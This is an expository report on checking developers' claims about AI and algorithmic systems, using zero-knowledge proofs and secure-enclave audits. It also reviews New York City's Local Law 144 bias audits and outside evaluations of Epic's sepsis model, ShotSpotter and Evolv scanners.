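A verifier can ask the developer to prove that the answers are genuine, instead of trying to detect altered ones. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the developer do this without revealing the model's weights. For the CV tool, the procedure would have four steps.

1. The developer publishes a *commitment* to version 2.1, a short code calculated from the weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later pretend that it stood for different ones.
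2. The verifier supplies 200 CVs.
3. The developer runs the tool on them and produces the impact ratio, along with a proof that the committed weights lead to this ratio.
4. The verifier runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

The verifier can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation. Many proof systems express the calculation as polynomials, formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from an enormous range, a developer with a false result will almost certainly fail the check. One common method verifies a sum of 2ᵏ terms in *k* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

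*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fairness. Because a proof about one set of people may not hold for others, it proves a limit on the fairness gap for any population with certain overall characteristics. The calculation uses the average difference between two groups in each input, such as income, and how far individuals can be from their group's average, which a census can supply. The model's weights limit how fast its output can change as its inputs change, so the system can calculate the largest gap that these differences could produce. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would need about four days for a model with 62,000. The limit covers an employer's applicants only if they fit the population figures, and the real gap may be smaller.

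*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to verifying a self-reported result. The developer commits to a language model's weights and proves to an auditor that they achieve the claimed score on a public set of test texts, without revealing anything else about the weights.

Other systems prove that a model gave a particular answer. Proving times vary widely even for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds on a 16-token text (a token is a word or part of one), while *NanoZK* (2026) projects about 14 minutes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds with the established system zkLLM, although checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

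Proof systems for large models are improving quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judged zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model at a rate that implies roughly 15 to 24 seconds for a 1,000-token text. Sable does not yet hide the model's weights, but the paper compares it with FlashProve, a system that hides them and works at a similar rate on a much larger model.

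| System | What the developer proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairZK | A limit on the fairness gap | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| Bits Under ZK-LLM | One run on 16 tokens | 124 million | 104 seconds |
| zkLLM | One run | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| Sable | One run, without hiding the weights | 32 billion | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

The times come from different computers and texts of different lengths, so they indicate only what is feasible. If the CV tool were a language model, proving its decisions on 10,000 CVs would take about 45 days at 388 seconds each, or about two days at Sable's rate. Proofs for a simple scoring model would take much less time.

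A verifier can save time by checking only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations in a sample of a model's layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose one layer in 80 is wrong and the verifier checks eight at random for each answer. The chance of finding the error is 10% for one answer, but over 99% across 50 answers with the same error. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes another shortcut, in which the developer reveals the values along one path through the network. The verifier can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but sees a small part of the weights.

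### Running the test in secure hardware

An *enclave* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to sign a *hash*, a digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. Outsiders can then confirm which software will handle their data before they send it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses enclaves to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the data. A public log stores the signed result. People who later use the model can check that their answers come from the model the enclave tested.

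Their prototype ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on three standard tests. It processed 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. The prototype used an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, which would have cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens without the enclave, so the choice of processor explains a little under half of the extra cost.

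The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version. It answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. The enclave can certify that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but a score for one version doesn't establish the score of the other.

Newer hardware removes much of this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran a model with 30 billion parameters in an enclave on one GPU and found this feasible but slower than running it without protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes later chips that also encrypt the connections between GPUs, which allows larger models.

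Companies have begun to use this method. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unpublished prompts on the model in GPU enclaves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

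This arrangement improves on a sealed test set, because the developer doesn't have to hand over its software and the tester doesn't have to reveal the questions. But both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. However, a single faulty chip could then leak the weights or the questions.

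The signature is also useful only if outsiders know what the signed software does. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) therefore builds every layer of that software from public code, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the hash. The paper also warns that an enclave could be insecure if an administrator can still change the software after the chip has signed it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show how many tests the developer ran before it. The developer could prove the results of all eight tests of the CV tool and publish only the best result. A public log of signed results would not solve this, because the developer can try out test sets on its own computers first. The verifier still has to choose the CVs or read the developer's test log.

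A proof also can't establish that the test suits its purpose. If the CVs come from nurses and the employer is hiring drivers, the developer can still prove the ratio for nurses. It can also prove an acceptable ratio for a tool that rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit that concludes "compliant" if a bank proves that its credit scores come from the declared, approved model. That answers the auditor's question, but a customer might take it to mean that the scores are fair, which nobody has checked.

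The commitment, like a fingerprint of the software, also has to cover the settings file. An audited party may also be able to alter what the auditor sees before the protected calculation starts or after it ends. To show that the tested tool is the one in use, the developer would also have to supply proofs or signatures for decisions about real applicants.

Secrecy makes the quality of the test harder to judge. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't object to a badly worded question or an unrepresentative set of CVs, because it never sees them. Someone independent of both sides should therefore review the test before anyone relies on the result.

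## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before.

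### Tools, auditors and figures

The law covers tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it and set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool is covered only if it produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output using a method in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. Software that only applies rules written by people is not covered.

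Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The CV tool would therefore need an audit at a company that lets it reject applicants automatically, but not at one where recruiters give its score the same weight as their own reading of the CV.

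The auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. Three things disqualify an auditor:

- having helped to use, develop or distribute the tool
- having an employment relationship, during the audit, with the tool's vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool
- having a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit

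These conditions exclude the developer's own staff and shareholders but still let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Black women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median of all candidates. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must state how many candidates' groups are unknown.

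The employer must post the audit summary in the employment section of its website, with the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply.

The rules set no minimum ratio for compliance. In one of DCWP's sample audits, which covers a "culture fit" score, white candidates have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and continue using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The 0.33 ratio is also imprecise because it compares only 12 Asian women with 16 Hispanic men. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.92, but the rules do not require auditors to report such an interval.

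### Real decisions, pooled and measured at the median

The auditor must normally use *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's decisions about real candidates. This is one of the law's better features, because a developer that must supply these records cannot test several sets of CVs and report only the best result. An employer may rely on *test data*, meaning any other data, only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and the audit summary must explain why test data was used.

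The auditor may also pool records from several employers. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. Suppose the CV tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small firm, a ratio of 0.6 between the women's rate and the men's. At a large firm, it advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, so the small firm can post a ratio of 0.96.

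The scoring rate can also understate a gap, because few employers interview everyone above the median. With equal numbers of men and women and scores that follow bell curves of equal width, about 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the CV tool's overall median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.82. At the high cut-off described earlier, which only 10% of men pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is about 0.62.

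### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

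The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had no clear connection to hiring. In one case, the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function. If such a function ignores candidates' race and sex, every group will get similar scores on average, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

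The published audits often departed from the rules or left readers without information they needed.

| Subject | What Gerchick and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Date the employer first used the tool, which the rules require | Not identifiable in 86% of audits |
| Job or position, which the rules do not explicitly require | Not identifiable in 62% of audits |
| A new audit every year | A 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 |
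| Impact ratios, which cannot exceed 1 under the rules' definition | At least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits |
| Race and sex of the candidates | Missing for some candidates in 83% of audits |

A missing follow-up audit is not necessarily a breach, since an employer that stops using a tool doesn't need a new audit, and the search may have missed some. The ratios above 1 are more troubling because they mean the auditor divided by the rate of a group other than the most selected one, which makes every other group look better. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the lowest ratio should be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, but an auditor who divides by the middle rate reports 0.8.

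In some audits, the selection rate in a table didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants in the same table. Rounding probably explains some of these cases, but not all. A reader with a calculator could find such errors without access to the software.

Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Nearly all of them concerned HireVue's tools, at companies including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits involved. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates, and the rules allow it. But an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the published result came from JetBlue's own hiring.

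### How to read the low ratios

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. When each tool's comparisons by sex, by race and by combined group were counted as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. The first percentage is higher because one low ratio is enough to count the whole audit. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the other sets showed no clear pattern.

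Chance alone can produce low ratios, so it doesn't follow that half of the tools discriminate. DCWP's sample audits compare 14 combined groups, and the more groups an auditor compares, the further apart the highest and lowest rates will be by chance. Suppose a tool gives every candidate the same 50% chance, and each of the 14 groups has 50 candidates. The highest rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, which makes the lowest ratio around 0.6. With 500 candidates in each group, the lowest ratio would be around 0.86.

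A high ratio is not proof of fairness either, though some auditors and vendors encouraged people to read it that way. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard showing every result in green. BABL AI, whose staff wrote the audit criteria for this law described earlier, said tools had "passed" even where race or sex data were missing for the vast majority of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm said a tool had failed.

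### Candidates of unknown race or sex

In several audits, the candidates with missing data outnumbered those whose race and sex the auditor knew. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much excluding the candidates with missing data can change the result, and the change can be large.

Suppose the CV tool, which advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, also assessed 50 candidates whose sex is unknown. The published ratio is still 0.8, but the true ratio depends on the sex of those 50 candidates and which of them the tool advanced.

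1. In the worst case for women, all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one. It then advanced 40 of 150 women, or 26.7%, and the ratio is 0.267/0.5, or about 0.53.
2. In the best case, all 50 were women and the tool advanced every one. It then advanced 90 of 150, or 60%, and the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

If the tool advanced *s* of a group's *n* known candidates and the demographics of *x* other candidates are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Dividing both limits by the highest published group rate gives the range for the ratio. A ratio of 1.2 means that women would have had the highest selection rate.

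The method holds the men's rate at 50%. If some of the unknown candidates were men, their results would change that rate too, and the range would widen slightly, to between about 0.52 and 1.30.

When the researchers applied the method to the published audits that gave enough information, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure rests on an extreme assumption, because the unknown candidates cannot all belong to every group at once. In a second calculation, the researchers assumed that the unknown candidates were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04. On this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8.

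Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8, and neither is an estimate of how many tools truly fall below 0.8. The proportional assumption may be too optimistic, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. An auditor could narrow the uncertainty a little, because the tool's decisions about candidates of unknown race are on record. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for these candidates and the range for each ratio.

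### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Unpublished audits are a bigger gap in the evidence. Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These percentages look like mass disobedience, but the researchers give seven possible reasons why an audit or notice may be missing:

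1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool is not covered.
4. It is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has had an audit and decided not to publish it.
6. It sends notices to candidates by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer in the first or sixth position may be fully compliant, and one in the fifth is breaking the law, but an outsider sees the same empty webpage in every case. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a state in which the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

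The third reason is probably the most important, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool. Only the employer knows how much that is, and it can reduce the weight in its written procedure. Recruiters who see a ranked list may still follow it.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination claim, which could cost much more. An employer with a poor result can also stop using the tool, which is a good outcome but leaves no public record.

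The published impact ratios are therefore not a fair sample of the tools in use. Suppose 30 of 100 tools have a low ratio, and half of the employers using those 30 keep their audits private while everyone else publishes. Only 15 of the 85 published audits, or 18%, would then show a low ratio. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, and the researchers think employers' discretion may help explain this.

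### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of these potential violations.

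Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations were real, but even if only half were, the department missed most of them. Both reviews examined compliance with the rules, so comparing them cannot show whether any published impact ratio was wrong. The comparison also doesn't cover employers that had published nothing, because the 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers with published audits.

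According to the state auditors, the department decided whether companies had broken the law without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, as it could have done. A lack of expertise probably contributed. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department she then led was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task.

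Mayuga also said that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, partly because complaints may not reach the department. When state auditors tested the city's telephone helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

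Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate without waiting for complaints, but the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The auditors' view is more useful to applicants, because a system based on complaints is least likely to find employers that keep their tools secret.

### What the city has done since

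The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly deadline, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools.

The department declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate the 17 potential violations fully, although it may look at some of them. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. The first argument is weak, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement. They write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicated audits. DCI sells audits under this law and would benefit if employers also expected more structured enforcement.

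Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. Its early cases included ones about delivery workers' pay and fees charged by employment agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By the autumn, AI had become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

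The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. These changes address Mayuga's complaint about resources, but the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 yet. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. In 2026, the Comptroller followed up a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI and found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and relies on agencies to declare what they use. Some of its risk assessments are voluntary. The city pointed out that its latest yearly report lists a record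 number of tools, but because agencies report their own tools, the record could reflect fuller reporting or only greater use of software.

A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The law required the city to create it by June 2026. City Hall later said the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced nothing more about the office's work when City & State published its report. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect city employees. It sets no deadline for finishing the study and leaves the rules on bias audits unchanged.

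### Lessons for other audit laws

Some of these weaknesses are specific to New York. The city regulates employers within its borders, so they are responsible for the audits, although most rent their tools from vendors that hold the data and software. The audits cover only race and sex, not age or disability. The median, the 2% exclusion and the test of how much weight an employer gives a tool are drafting choices that another legislature could avoid.

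Other problems would probably arise under any audit law. If companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, nobody can measure compliance. Gerchick and colleagues therefore suggest that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all audits in one place and keep old versions. Registration wouldn't catch an employer that denies using a tool, but it would give inspectors a list to compare with vendors' customer records.

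An outside auditor can also verify little without the raw records. The law sets no standard for auditors' access to the tool or its data, and the published audits rarely state what access the auditor had. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. A stronger law would entitle the auditor to the original list of applicants and the tool's log of decisions.

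The regulator also has to check some of the audits itself. The Comptroller's staff found potential violations in published documents that the city had already reviewed, so the easiest improvement is to read them more carefully. To find out whether the figures are true, the regulator would have to recalculate a random sample of them from the raw records, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

Despite its faults, the law has produced a public set of selection rates for named hiring tools, which the Canadian, Californian and federal assessments do not require. Dozens of audits contain ratios that the employer or vendor would rather not have published. Researchers could find the missing data, duplicates and arithmetical errors only because the law required companies to publish their numbers.

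The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Adding one would give employers even more reason to claim that their tools are not covered, and a simple threshold of 0.8 for every group would fail many fair tools when groups of candidates are small. A legislature that wanted a pass mark would therefore also need registration, larger samples and a statistical test of whether chance could explain a gap between groups.

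## Systems whose reported results were tested by outsiders

When an outside tester's result differs from the developer's, the developer may have misreported its own, or the two may have measured different things. Their results are comparable only if four conditions hold:

1. Both tests used the same version of the system.
2. Both used the same metric, including the same definition of a correct answer and the same rule about which outputs count.
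3. Both drew their cases from the same population.
4. Both used the same threshold, the cut-off at which the system acts. The AUC doesn't need this condition, because it covers every cut-off.

If all four conditions hold and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the remaining explanations are a mistake, selective reporting or a false statement. If any condition fails, both figures can be true. The gap may still matter a great deal to a deployer. A hospital, for example, needs to know how well an alarm works on its own patients.

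### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the company's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

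*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

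Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, and raising it would have lowered the sensitivity. The hospital's own committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model might have caught and clinicians might have missed. That is a benefit, but the model flagged about 38 stays for each of those patients.

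Different definitions of sepsis better explain the discrepancy. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong.

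Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed that evaluation results depend heavily on which scores are included. They used each patient's highest score from 77,582 stays at the same hospital, but changed the point after which they excluded scores.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity at a score of 6 | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
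|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts high scores in patients who already had sepsis as correct predictions. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had begun treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When only the scores before those orders were counted, the model did no better than chance. Part of that drop probably comes from having less data early in a stay, because the performance of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

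Epic's range lies between the first two rows. The choice of metric could therefore account for the whole gap, although only a rerun on Epic's own test data could confirm that. The patient population probably contributed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker.

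These results still matter to patients of the more than 100 organisations that were using the original model in August 2025. They no longer describe the model in use at hospitals that have switched to version 2. Epic began developing that version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

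Epic staff told Wong, Currey and colleagues in an online meeting that version 2 of the company's sepsis model had achieved an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers then tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
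|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the outsiders' figures for version 2 were about as good as the developer's, or better. The original model ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the improvement can't be due to a difference in population. Some of it may come from each site having tuned version 2 to its own past patients.

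The last row of the table shows that the agreement doesn't cover every patient. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers followed that advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count, so the AUC describes only patients for whom the model could give a usable warning. The second row shows why a hospital can't copy another's threshold. With a cut-off of 37, the model caught 60% of cases at Emory but would have caught a much smaller share at Michigan.

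The choice of metric can change the result even for the same version and the same patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays in three Massachusetts hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they checked throughout the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. With the second method, false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. The later figures are closer to what nurses answering the alarms experience, though a manager choosing software might reasonably look at the first.

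### ShotSpotter's missing evidence

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its developer, also called ShotSpotter until it became SoundThinking in 2023, said the system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* also gives a false positive rate of 0.5% across all customers over four years, and credits the figure to an independent analytics firm. That firm, Edgeworth Analytics, prepared its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) for ShotSpotter.

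Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 ShotSpotter gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun-related crime after 9.1% of them, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*.

About 250 of those alerts were false if the company's rate held in Chicago, and about 45,600 were if every alert without evidence was false. Nearly all of the difference comes from how alerts that nobody can confirm are counted. The company counts them as correct unless someone reports that there was no gunfire, while anyone who reads the inspector general's figure as an error rate counts them as false unless police find evidence. Both assumptions are bad, because a gun fired into the air can leave no evidence, and an officer who finds nothing may not tell the company.

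The second possibility can make a large difference. If police reported only one false alert in twenty, a recorded rate of 0.5% would mean a true rate of 10%.

Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general, said the study was about "operational value", not technical accuracy, and the inspector general's office did not present its figure as an error rate. Operational value may be the more useful thing to measure for a city deciding whether to send officers to thousands of alerts.

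The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, used data from Chicago's emergency management office in a study critical of ShotSpotter. The company also paid Edgeworth Analytics to review that study. The resulting *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021) concluded that these data can't show whether an alert was gunfire. The objection is fair but applies equally to the company's figure, which relies on a lack of complaints.

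The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* covers the Chicago review and a second one, by New York City's Comptroller. According to the New York audit, published in 2024, police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts in June 2023 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. The error rate is 5% if only the unfounded alerts count as false, and 87% if the unconfirmed ones count too. Even the lower rate is ten times the company's, although it covers only one city in one month.

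Most of the gap between the company's results and the outsiders' results comes from using different metrics, and the true error rate remains unknown. A city could estimate it more precisely by choosing alerts at random and searching those locations thoroughly. Experts could also listen to the recordings without knowing how the company had classified them. Neither method would reveal the shots that the microphones missed. Measuring those would require firing guns at known times and places.

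All these figures are history now. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024, while New York kept it after the Comptroller's audit.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are supposed to detect weapons without stopping people for their keys. A sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner in 2021 and produced a public report and a private one. In 2022, the trade publication IPVM reported that Evolv had influenced the public version. The BBC then reported that, according to the private version, the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help people get weapons past its scanners.

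With only 24 attempts, the ten misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 24% to 61%, but even the low end would matter to a school. Both reports covered the same scanner and the same tests, so readers of one learned less because it omitted results, not because of differences in version, metric, population or threshold. Evolv's security argument might justify withholding which knives got through, but a buyer needed to know that some did.

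Evolv also had to retract a claim that a British government security agency had tested its scanner. The agency told the BBC that it did not do that kind of testing. Evolv then named a private company that had tested the scanner against the agency's standards, but that company said it had not validated the system.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had made false claims about how well its scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless items. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the claims as "false and unsubstantiated". *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) says they included claims that the scanner could detect all weapons and that it outperformed traditional metal detectors.

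Such claims depend heavily on the sensitivity setting. A higher setting catches more knives but also stops more people carrying laptops. A seller could therefore report an accurate detection rate from one setting and an accurate false alarm rate from another, even though no customer could get both at once.

The proposed order barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapons detection and let some schools cancel their multi-year contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) records that Evolv agreed to the terms, so the court did not have to decide whether the allegations were true. The settlement shows that the regulator thought Evolv lacked evidence, but it doesn't provide an independent detection rate. The 2021 test results may not apply to a scanner with newer software.

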